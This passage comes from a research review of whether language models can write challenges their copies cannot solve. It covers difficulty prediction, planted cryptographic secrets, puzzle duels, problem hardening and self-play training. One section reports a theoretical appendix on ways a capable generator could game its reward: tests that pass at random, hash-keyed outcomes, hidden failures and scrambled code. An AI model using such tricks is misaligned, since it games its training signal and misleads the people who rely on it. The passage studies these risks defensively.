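A generator could try to compensate by targeting its own weaknesses. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they expected to get wrong, give the correct answer and explain why they would fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France, explaining that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, explaining that the digits would be hard to recall, but it answered correctly.

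These examples are striking, but the experiment is informal, and its instructions made success unlikely. They asked for the correct answer, which was in effect a validity gate, and a model that can supply the answer while writing a factual question can usually supply it again in a fresh context. The explanations are better evidence of poor self-knowledge, since the models predicted errors they didn't make.

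In a larger test, Ezra and colleagues gave 15 models 250 groups of four exam questions, along with the answers, and asked them to rank the questions in each group by how hard they would find them. The true ranking counted questions the model answered correctly as easier than those it got wrong, and used response length to order questions with the same result. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

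#### Writing to a requested difficulty

Models also have trouble writing questions of a requested difficulty. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, asked GPT-4o mini for questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10 and measured their real difficulty by how often a panel of models got them wrong. For questions modelled on a broad academic exam, the correlation between requested and real difficulty was only 0.021. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the finished questions were little better, with a correlation of 0.089. Having it attempt each question several times and counting how often its answers differed from the supplied one gave a better estimate, with a correlation of 0.415.

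So attempting the questions gave the model far more information about their difficulty than reasoning about them did. But judging difficulty by attempts also makes a question look hard if its reference answer is wrong.

*Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1 mini. After seeing a few examples, the model wrote questions at specified difficulty levels, and 77 question-answering systems attempted them. The requested difficulty was unrelated to the measured difficulty. Generators trained to control difficulty did write harder questions when asked, so models can learn to do this.

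Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o write 385 new problems based on ones that the practice site LeetCode labels Hard. The instructions called for large inputs and tight constraints. When GPT-4o later labelled its own problems, it called 384 Medium and one Hard. It also labelled 321 of 385 real Hard problems Easy, but Tabib and Deedar had removed the numerical limits from those problems, which made their difficulty harder to judge. The study didn't measure how hard GPT-4o's own problems were, so the Medium labels may have been right and GPT-4o may have failed to write hard problems.

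#### Predicting success on code

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve.

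Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved a task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. A model writing challenges in ordinary use has no such restriction and can work through its draft first.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a model writing challenges. They asked an agent to predict whether another agent built on the same model would complete a software task. The predicting agent could read the code but not run it. It gave its estimate before the attempt in one test and after seeing the finished patch in another.

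The table below covers 100 difficult tasks. AUROC is the chance that an agent gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
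| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 has two drafts, one that its copy would solve and one that its copy would fail, and submits the one it rates as less likely to be solved. Its AUROC of about 0.64 means it would submit the one its copy would fail about 64% of the time. That is not much better than chance, and with only 100 tasks the true figure could be close to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they gave it almost no basis for choosing between drafts.

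Telling a model about its failures doesn't necessarily make it better at judging what it can do. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid coding tasks, half of them within the model's ability, with a penalty for failure. The models saw the result of each task they accepted. Several, including the Claude Sonnet models, earned more as the series went on, but mainly because they turned down more tasks. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

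#### Signs of better self-knowledge

Some evidence points the other way. *Search2Skill* (2026) gave four Qwen3 models science questions and let them either answer directly or search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they later got wrong. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), by contrast, models almost never declined arithmetic puzzles beyond their ability. Under ordinary instructions, only one model expressed doubt unprompted, in less than 1% of cases.

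A model may attempt a puzzle without expecting to solve it, so part of this difference may be habit. The type of task may also matter. The science questions often depended on missing knowledge, while the arithmetic puzzles were chosen because they require none. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar split when they trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its internal activity as it read a question. On factual questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activity predicted its success slightly better than the other model's activity did, but it had no such advantage in mathematics.

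A model may also contain information about difficulty that doesn't show up in its answers. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that a simple classifier could recover human difficulty ratings from models' internal activity, even though models do badly when asked to estimate difficulty. However, human ratings don't directly measure how difficult a problem is for the model.

Self-knowledge may matter less for beating a copy than a good general sense of what AI models find hard. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. On its capability test, models that saw the exact questions predicted their own pattern of successes with a correlation of 0.43. When the same models answered for "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was almost the same (0.40). The average performance of the other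 models predicted a model's results far better, at 0.83.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation on this test was specific to the individual model. A generator could therefore find topics that are hard for its copy by looking for topics that are hard for models in general, but models are only moderately good at finding those too.

### Why poor aim is not enough

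If a generator doesn't know where its blind spots are, it should hit them by accident. If 20% of the drafts it might write fall in a blind spot and it chooses among them at random, ten drafts would include at least one hit about 89% of the time. To avoid its blind spots altogether, it would have to know where they were or be wrong about them in a very consistent way. The AUROC figures for coding agents are slightly above 0.5, which suggests that agents trying to hit a weakness would do so at least as often as by chance.

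A model with limited self-knowledge should therefore do about as well on its own challenges as on similar ones from elsewhere. For its scores to be near-perfect, something else must remove or prevent challenges that accidentally fall in its blind spots. A gate that keeps only drafts the model has solved removes them. If the model never solves the 20% of drafts in its blind spots and solves each of the other 80% with probability 0.95, its average solve rate is 76% before the gate and 95% after it.

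A generator's ability to target a difficulty still matters despite the gate. If it could reliably write drafts with *p* = 0.2, one in five would be accepted, and its copy would still fail 80% of those. So few accepted challenges are this hard partly because generators are poor at targeting difficulty. Almost none are completely out of reach because the gate filters those out.

Selection can happen informally. A coding agent asked for a challenge may try an idea, fail to get its own solution working and switch to something simpler before showing anyone the result. This could have happened in the microblog author's first round, but the post doesn't describe any discarded drafts. Recombining familiar ideas could also have made it rare for a challenge to hit a blind spot by accident, if the agent had few blind spots among those ideas.

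Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, changed both what the model was asked to write and how its problems were validated. They collected problems from a standard mathematics benchmark that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong in all five attempts. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed hypotheses about which topics caused the failures. Llama then wrote new problems on those topics, and fresh runs of Llama attempted them. The reference answers came from three other models and human checks, so a problem could count as valid even if Llama couldn't solve it.

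Llama solved only 45% of the problems it wrote about modular arithmetic and divisibility. On the other nine sets, its solve rate ranged from 55% to 95%. Fu and colleagues tried five ways of dividing up mathematics, and in each, the hypothesis that better fitted Llama's past failures produced the harder set. This suggests that a model can write challenges it often fails if someone else tells it what kind of problem to write.

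Llama solved 157 of the 200 problems across all ten sets, or 78.5%, compared with 77% on the original benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect from a generator with little ability to target weaknesses and an independent gate, although the new problems may have been easier than the old ones. Each set has only 20 problems, so one error changes its solve rate by five points. Llama also wrote no set without a hypothesis for comparison, and there was no other model's solve rate to show whether divisibility problems were a particular weakness of Llama's.

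Even this check removed some of the hard drafts. Fu and colleagues report that Llama wrote more flawed problems when the hypotheses were most accurate, which is where it was weakest. Those problems had to be removed, but this left fewer problems on the topics Llama was most likely to fail on. A model that is bad at a subject may also be bad at writing valid problems about it, in which case an outside verifier only partly removes the selection effect.

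### How well the evidence separates the causes

The strongest explanation is selection. If a pipeline accepts a draft only when the model solves it, and drafts vary in difficulty, the accepted drafts must have a higher average solve rate than the full set. To measure how much higher, researchers would need to know how often the model solves the valid drafts that were rejected, but most pipelines discard them.

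Researchers have tested directly for limited self-knowledge on several kinds of task and found it in most of them. Its effect on self-solve rates is less certain. Fu and colleagues' result supports such an effect, but they changed the topic of the problems along with the information about Llama's weaknesses, and some topics may be harder than others.

Recombination remains a plausible explanation because many generated problems look like this, but the same problems would also be easy if the generator had set the difficulty too low. A cleaner experiment would have an outside verifier judge every draft and would keep all the valid ones. Some generators would get unfamiliar techniques to build on, and others would get a record of their copy's failures. The change in each group's solve rate would show how much each cause contributes.

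## How a model can write a challenge it cannot solve

In a few seconds, an agent that can run code can write a challenge that its copy can't solve. It picks two random prime numbers of about 300 digits each, multiplies them, and sets the task of finding either prime from the product. The copy has the same mathematical knowledge but not the primes, and no publicly known method would find them on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. The agent has the answer only because it chose the primes, and without a record of them it couldn't solve the challenge either.

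More attempts might have solved many of the earlier exceptions to containment, but they wouldn't help here. If factoring is as hard as it seems, strict containment therefore fails at any realistic budget. The generator only needs something the solver lacks, such as a secret number or a record of how earlier solvers failed, and doesn't have to be better at mathematics.

### Planting a secret

Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, introduced the format of Henniger and Poesia's duels, in which a solver looks for an input that makes a program return true. One of the 2021 puzzles asks for a factor *d* of a large number *n*, and its checker is one line:

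```python
def f(d, n):
    return 1 < d < n and n % d == 0
```

The first condition rules out 1 and *n*, which always divide *n*, and the second requires that dividing *n* by *d* leaves no remainder. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second even when *n* has 600 digits, but finding *d* takes far longer. Schuster and colleagues' *n* has 60 digits, and they note that factoring it requires an advanced algorithm such as the quadratic sieve. Good software can still factor it quickly, but the work grows steeply with the number of digits.

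The secret should be random, because a copy of the generator may recall any value the generator recalls. In Henniger and Poesia's duels, GPT-5.4 disguised a factoring problem whose intended answer was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a famous prime. Grok 4.20 didn't find it, but a second GPT-5.4 might well try that number early. GPT-5.5's challenge required a number from the first Bitcoin block. Finding it by search could take up to 4.3 billion tries, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled it.

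The checker also has to reject easy answers that the generator overlooked. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle whose intended answer was 233341700023, and GPT-5.5 solved it by answering 1. Schuster and colleagues automatically test their puzzles for trivial solutions such as small integers, but GPT-3 still found a five-character solution to a puzzle for which their own solution was 88 characters long.

### Professor Grouse and Gauss

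A planted secret works only if the calculation that hides it is hard to reverse. Cryptographers call a function *f* one-way if it is easy to compute but, given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, no efficient algorithm has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but multiplying two large primes is a leading candidate. Lecture notes from MIT describe *x* as a solution and *f*(*x*) as its problem, so anyone who picks a random *x* and computes *f*(*x*) gets a hard problem and its answer.

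Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explained why this matters with a story about a schoolteacher. Professor Grouse asks his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss embarrasses him by answering easily. Obsessed with revenge, Grouse wants problems that Gauss can't solve but that Grouse can later answer in front of the class.

Such problems need short solutions that are easy to check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP, and they call the class that a computer can solve efficiently P. Whether Grouse can get his revenge depends on which of five possible worlds he lives in, and nobody has shown which one is ours.

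| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss and then give the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No |
| Heuristica | Hard NP problems exist but are hard to find | Only after a long search |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions | No, because Grouse can't solve them either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Yes |
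| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Yes |

Pessiland and Minicrypt both have plenty of hard problems, but only in Minicrypt can anyone produce a hard problem together with its solution. Suppose Grouse has a procedure that turns random bits into a problem and its answer. In Pessiland, Gauss can work backwards from the problem to some random bits that would have produced it, then run the procedure on them to get an answer. In Minicrypt, Grouse can pick a random *x*, show Gauss *f*(*x*) and keep *x* secret, and Gauss has no efficient way to find an input that gives *f*(*x*).

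A model can ask its copy to settle a famous open problem. Schuster and colleagues' collection, for example, includes a puzzle whose solution would disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The copy will almost certainly fail, but the generator, like Grouse in Pessiland, has no reference solution either, so the challenge isn't a valid member of G.

The generator also needs a reliable way to produce hard instances, because choosing a type of problem known to be difficult isn't enough. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, but only in the worst case. Impagliazzo points out that one NP-complete problem can be easy on most of the instances people meet in practice while another is not.

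### Ciphers their designers cannot break

In 1998, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned amateur cipher designers that anyone can create a cipher they cannot break themselves. If he is right, a model should easily be able to write a cipher that a copy of itself cannot break.

The remark was a warning because a designer's failure to break a cipher is poor evidence that it is strong. Designers test the attacks they know, and they have usually built the cipher to resist those same attacks. A weakness they don't know about can survive both the design and the testing. A second instance of the same model has the same attacks available, so its failure to break the cipher adds little evidence. Cryptographers trust a cipher after many people with different methods have spent years trying and failing to break it.

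Even a weak cipher is a counterexample to containment if the copy can't break it. It would be more informative than a strong one, because an expert who broke it would expose something the model didn't know.

The microblog author's feather cipher probably didn't test Schneier's claim. The solver had a program that performed the decryption, so it had to work out what the code did and reproduce it rather than break a cipher without the key.

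### Cryptography in the puzzle duels

Henniger and Poesia's rules don't restrict cryptographic puzzles. They prompt the generator to make the puzzle as hard as it can and not to repeat earlier ones. The strongest generators often wrote cryptographic puzzles. When Henniger and Poesia had a model label the puzzles by topic, it tagged 50.7% of GPT-5.5's as cryptography and 48.3% of GPT-5.4's as hashing, which turns an input into a short string that is meant to be hard to trace back. Three other models attempted the valid puzzles outside the duels and solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits.

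Even so, fresh instances of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 solved most of the puzzles that the same model had written, so it is very unlikely that most of those puzzles hid random secrets behind strong one-way functions.

The likely obstacle is that the prompts gave the models no way to run code. To hide a secret behind a hash function, a generator has to include the secret's hash in the puzzle, and it can't calculate a real one without running code. It can recall a published example, which its copy may also recall, or invent a function simple enough to work out by hand, which may also be simple enough to reverse. One GPT-5.5 puzzle hid a password under two layers of encoding, but the final layer relied on a test example from a published internet standard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the password. DeepSeek V3.2 tried a small version of RSA, a cipher based on products of primes, and got its own calculation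 wrong.

Neither the opponent nor a fresh instance of the generator solved 479 of the valid puzzles, or about 5%. GPT-5.4 wrote 99 of these. Each solver had only one attempt, so some of the failures may be due to bad luck or careless errors. In another puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer but lost the round because it put formatting marks around the answer.

### Time, hidden state and outside ideas

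Extra time can give a generator an advantage even without a one-way function. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. Schuster and colleagues use a milder version of this advantage in some of their puzzles. They first solve an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and then ask for a route that meets a length limit based on their solution. The solver sees the limit but not the program that produced it.

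Impagliazzo describes how the advantage might grow. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time *T* to think up and 2*T* to solve, the second takes 3*T* to reach, including the work on the first, and 6*T* to solve. The third takes 9*T* to reach and 18*T* to solve, and the times keep tripling. A generator that kept building on its own solutions could pull ahead of a copy that saw only the last problem, though a copy with more computing time might catch up.

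A challenge can also be hard because it hides state from the solver. The model that writes a simulated cooling system knows which gauge is faulty, while the solver has to find out by acting. The challenge is a fair test of investigation if the available actions can reveal the fault. Otherwise, giving the solver more time won't help.

A generator may also have a document that its copy has never seen, or an idea from a person. If the solver needs a fact from the document, the challenge mainly tests whether it has the document. A person's idea can be more useful when the solver needs no extra information, because it can lead the generator to a kind of challenge it wouldn't have thought of. The deniable-encryption trick, for example, came from a person. Giving the solver the same advantage can show how much that advantage matters. If a fresh instance succeeds with the document or the extra time,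 that advantage probably explains the original failure.

### Learning from solvers' attempts

Models are poor at predicting which challenges their copies will fail, but they don't need to if they get feedback from solvers' attempts. In Henniger and Poesia's duels, generators got only limited feedback, since they never saw their opponents' reasoning. The share of valid puzzles that opponents solved fell from 84% in the first round to 74% in the last. Without a comparison group that saw no history, we can't tell how much of that fall came from the feedback.

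In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) gave the generator much more detail when they built P2NPCBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Its 12 families each pair an NP-complete problem with a similar one that has an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm. In one family, the task is to colour the points in a network so that no two linked points match. This is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two, because the colour of one point then determines the colours of all the points connected to it.

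Sayeedi and colleagues used hardening, which means rewriting a challenge repeatedly until chosen solvers fail it, while keeping it valid:

1. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a problem adapted from textbooks and public catalogues, along with its complexity class and the intended algorithm. It rewrites the wording without changing any correct answer. For instance, it may move the problem to a new setting, state a limit indirectly or make a hard problem look as if it has an easy shortcut.
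2. A validity gate checks the new version. A reference solution that people have verified must reproduce the examples, and automatic scans look for changed limits and words that give away the algorithm. A model outside the panel of solvers must solve the problem and pass the basic tests. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the wording and must give full marks for faithfulness to the original task.
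3. A panel of four models attempts the problem: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 Coder and GLM-5.
4. An analysis of the panel's reasoning and programs looks for a shortcut that all the successful models used.
5. The generator rewrites the problem to remove that shortcut, using a record of what worked in earlier rounds. If the shortcut is part of the task itself, the system looks for test inputs that break the successful programs instead.

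The loop ends when every panel member has failed or the problem has gone through ten rounds of hardening. Sayeedi and colleagues then tested 12 models outside the panel on the original and final versions of the problems. Average success fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the polynomial-time problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems. About half the decline came in the first three rounds.

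Testing on other models matters because a loop that runs until a solver fails can seem to work even when rewriting does nothing. A solver that succeeds four times in five will probably fail at least once in ten rounds. The 12 test models took no part in the loop, so chance failures there can't explain their results, although some of these models are closely related to panel members.

Hardening didn't change which algorithm solves each problem, but it made the right algorithm harder to recognise and may have added harder test inputs. On an easy form of logical satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the success rate fell from 94.0% to 45.4%. A generator could exploit the same weakness in its own copy, which may be able to implement the algorithm but fail to identify it as the one the problem needs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was neither on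 the panel nor among the test models, so this experiment doesn't measure how often such failures would happen.

Some failures came from crashes or misread input. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems, and nearly half of the crashes that Sayeedi and colleagues examined came from malformed code, such as a program cut off partway through. In two rewrites of a network problem, the first line of input included a cost limit that a reader had to notice in the prose. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed it in one rewrite and Gemma-3-27B missed it in the other, so both misread the input. These misreadings show that disguising the input format can make a model fail, but not that the models lacked the right algorithm.

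Some rewrites were also unfaithful to the originals. Three students checked a sample of 480 and judged 20, or 4.2%, unfaithful by majority vote. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the unchecked statements had a similar error rate, about 70 more would remain in the benchmark.

The students rejected 5% of the sampled NP-complete rewrites and 3.3% of the polynomial-time ones. Even if the models had solved all of the originals and failed all of the faulty rewrites, faults at that rate would explain only a small part of the fall. The true error rate could be higher, since the students compared the wording without solving the problems. The sample also covered every round of hardening, and the final versions may contain more errors than the early ones.

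### Which failures reveal a gap in the model

A model fails some challenges because nobody could solve them. Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle whose answer must equal zero and have a negative reciprocal. The intended answer was negative zero, which works in some number systems, but Python raises an error on division by zero, so no input can pass the checker. A challenge to factor a 600-digit number has a solution, but in practice anyone who doesn't already know the factors will fail. It is a counterexample to containment, but we learn nothing about the particular model from it.

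Other challenges are unfair because the solver lacks necessary information. A useful test is whether a perfect reasoner with unlimited time could find the answer from what the solver received and was allowed to do. The factoring challenge passes because a product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors. The deniable-encryption challenge may fail if the instructions gave the solver no reason to reject the decoy.

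A failure points to a gap in the model only when the challenge is hard but someone else can solve it. The other solver should have the same information and a similar budget, and the model should fail repeatedly. A 60-digit factoring challenge could qualify if other agents used the quadratic sieve and the model never did. The validity gate in P2NPCBench partly enforces this requirement by having a model outside the panel solve every rewrite. However, that model only has to pass the basic tests, so the gate doesn't guarantee that any model can pass the largest and hardest tests.

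## What happens when a generator is trained to defeat a solver

Feedback from solvers can help a generator write harder challenges even when its weights stay fixed. Self-play goes further and uses the feedback to change the weights, so that a model learns from tasks that it, or a copy of it, generates. Most recent systems use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. They run roughly the same loop:

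1. The model, prompted as a generator, writes a task.
2. A validity gate rejects the task if it is broken.
3. The same model, prompted as a solver, attempts the task several times.
4. The solver earns a reward for each success. The generator's reward depends on the solve rate and is usually highest when the solver succeeds sometimes but not always.
5. An update changes the weights using both rewards, and the loop starts again.

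If a model can solve most of the challenges it writes, this training loop might expand the range of challenges it can write and the range it can solve together. Or it might only make the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

### Planting bugs in real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop on real code repositories with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. The generator gets a repository without instructions for testing it, works out how to run the tests, and introduces a bug. It then deletes or weakens some tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug.

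The validity gate checks each bug by running tests. The chosen tests must all pass on the original code, and some must fail once the bug is added. For each file the generator changed, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the file contributes to the bug. None of these checks requires a solver to succeed, because the original code is a working reference solution.

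The solver gets the broken code and the tests that the generator removed, and has to make all the tests pass. It can't look up the original code because the system deletes the project's history. The code left by a failed repair can become a new task, so the model also practises on its own mistakes.

The generator's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug:

- −1 if the task fails the gate
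- −α if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)*s* if 0 < *s* < 1

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically gave the solver eight attempts, which produces these rewards:

| Successful repairs out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's reward | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |

One success earns the most, but the generator can't aim for exactly one. At best it can choose a task that each attempt solves with some probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, its expected reward is

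R(*p*) = 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

The last term is the penalty for cases in which all eight attempts fail. The expected reward peaks at *p* ≈ 0.26, close to the "around 0.2" that Wei and colleagues report. At *p* = 0.05, the expected reward is −0.28 because all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time.

So the reward encourages tasks that the solver fails about three-quarters of the time and discourages tasks that it always fails. A valid bug that the model can never fix would be a counterexample to containment, but the generator gets no more reward for it than for a trivial bug. Such a bug also gives the solver no successful attempt to learn from.

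Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than one trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the model had learned more than the format of its own tasks.

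Little of this gain came from rewarding the generator for defeating the solver. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for passing the gate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy solve rate gives the generator too little information about what made a bug hard. The generator's instructions seem to have mattered more. When simply asked for a bug, it tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The results were best when it was told to remove large pieces of code or restore old versions. Continuing to generate bugs during training also worked better than using a fixed set from earlier runs.

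### How a capable generator could stop the learning

Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that the game between generator and solver is not guaranteed to produce a strong solver, because a capable generator could earn its best reward without teaching the solver anything useful. In chess, by contrast, a program that plays against itself for long enough can become extremely strong.

The simplest trick is a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The generator could write a test that hashes the solver's code and uses the hash to decide whether to pass. The result would be fixed for each solution but look random across solutions. Even if the generator couldn't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly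 that the solver couldn't find it.

A generator could also stick to one narrow kind of task and adjust its difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the generator can keep lengthening the numbers as the solver improves. Or it can combine several tasks into one. A solver that fixes each of four bugs 70% of the time fixes all four only 24% of the time. That is close to the ideal solve rate, but there may be nothing new to the solver in any of the bugs.

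Wei and colleagues describe these strategies in theory and did not observe them, and a generator that doesn't understand its training set-up might never find them. If they are right, though, a generator that gets too good at earning its reward will write tasks that train the solver less well. They recommend keeping the generator close to its original instructions, basing its tasks on varied real code and limiting how far self-play goes.

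### Whether a model has anything to teach its copy

Even a well-behaved generator might run out of useful tasks. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem it calls information symmetry. The generator and the solver draw on the same knowledge, which the paper argues prevents real challenge and leads to simpler, more repetitive tasks. Wei and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not the far greater knowledge in real codebases.

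*SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) goes furthest, calling the generator's extra information the "sole source of learning signal" in its loop. That would be too strong as a claim about self-play in general, because a model can also learn from running code. A perfect reasoner who knew the rules of Python could work out an ordinary program's output without running it, so seeing the output would teach it nothing. But a real model has gaps in its knowledge and makes mistakes in long calculations, which the output can correct.

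Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more formal version of this objection. They accept that a model creates no new Shannon information when it turns what is in its weights into questions and answers. But Shannon's measure ignores how much work it takes to get from one to the other. Suppose *f* is a one-way function that gives every *n*-bit input *X* a different output *Y*. Let H_poly(*A*|*B*) be how unpredictable *A* remains to a reasoner who knows *B* but has limited computing time. Then, for some constant *c* > 0,

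H_poly(*X*|*Y*) − H_poly(*Y*|*X*) ≥ *c* log *n*

With unlimited time, both quantities would be zero, because *X* and *Y* determine each other. With limited time, recovering *X* from *Y* is harder than computing *Y* from *X*, which is why a planted secret can defeat a solver with the same weights.

#### Hard tasks that teach nothing

A hard task still has to contain something the solver can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues separate the two by asking how compactly a learner with a given size and computing time could describe the training data *D*. They look for the model *P* that minimises

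|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*D*)]

The first term is the length of a description of the model, and the second is the average length of a description of the data using the model. For the best such model, the first term measures the structure available to the learner, and the second measures what still looks random. Easy tasks score low on both. The factors of a 600-digit number would look almost entirely random to a solver, so practising on such problems would teach it nothing.

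Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated this measure in small self-play experiments with code. Tasks that asked the solver to reconstruct a program from an input and its output had much more learnable structure than tasks that asked it to predict an output or find an input. The same weights can therefore produce more or less useful tasks, depending on the kind of task. As self-play continued, though, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the generator's tasks lost variety. The measure is new, and Liu, Qi and colleagues caution that the structure it detects isn't always useful for real tasks.

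#### Giving the generator something to read

*SPICE* gives the generator information that the solver lacks by showing it a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. Because the solver doesn't see the passage, the generator's instructions require questions that the solver could still work out without it. The generator's reward is highest when half the solver's attempts succeed.

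This training raised the average scores of four small models across mathematics and general reasoning by 5.7 to 11.9 points. It worked better for all four than self-play without documents or a code-only self-play system, whose tasks Python could check. The documents therefore seem to have provided a benefit that running code did not, although the benchmarks covered many subjects that practice with code might not help with.

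Park and colleagues replaced the passages with a graph of links between claims, figures and results in scientific papers. The generator sees a path through the graph and writes a question about it, while the solver sees only the question. A small vision-language model improved by 4.3 points on questions that followed one link, 6.5 on two links and 8.5 on three. The main comparison is with self-play that used no graph, rather than with a solver that could also see the path, so the result is better evidence for training on such graphs than for the claim that hidden information is the only source of learning.

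### When broken tasks get through

Self-play can also fail because the generator's tasks are faulty. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the validity gate from that of the rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. The gate accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

The solver earned its reward for matching either the program's real output or its own other attempts at the same task. The generator's reward rose as the solver's success rate fell, with success measured against either the real output or the output the generator supplied. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

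| Gate | Generator's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
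| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the model improved under every reward in the table, even when nothing told the solver whether its answers were right. With the gate off, its accuracy in Python fell almost to zero under every reward. The two kinds of solver reward failed for different reasons:

- *Agreement:* the solver could earn full marks by giving the same wrong answer every time, and ambiguous tasks made this easiest.
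- *Real output:* the training set filled with programs whose output could vary from run to run, so the supposedly correct answer told the solver little. This didn't happen in the tiny language, where the solver rewarded for real outputs stayed near its starting accuracy.

These results also count against a strict version of information symmetry. The model improved even though the generator had no documents and the only outside help was a few starting tasks and the interpreter. Part of the jump from 14% may come from learning to format answers, but the model also got better at finding inputs and writing code.

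Surprisingly, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the generator's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that access to real outputs led the generator to write cleaner tasks, so the solver's attempts could more easily reach the same answer.

The gate didn't have to be perfect. Accuracy in Python was 65% when it let through 20% of faulty programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. The effect of smaller leaks is less clear. A 5% leak from the start left accuracy almost unchanged at 67%. But when Pu and colleagues introduced the same leak after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy had dropped to 48% by step 500, compared with 69% without the leak. A late leak might be more harmful, or the difference might come from variation between runs.

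#### Checking tasks for agents that use tools

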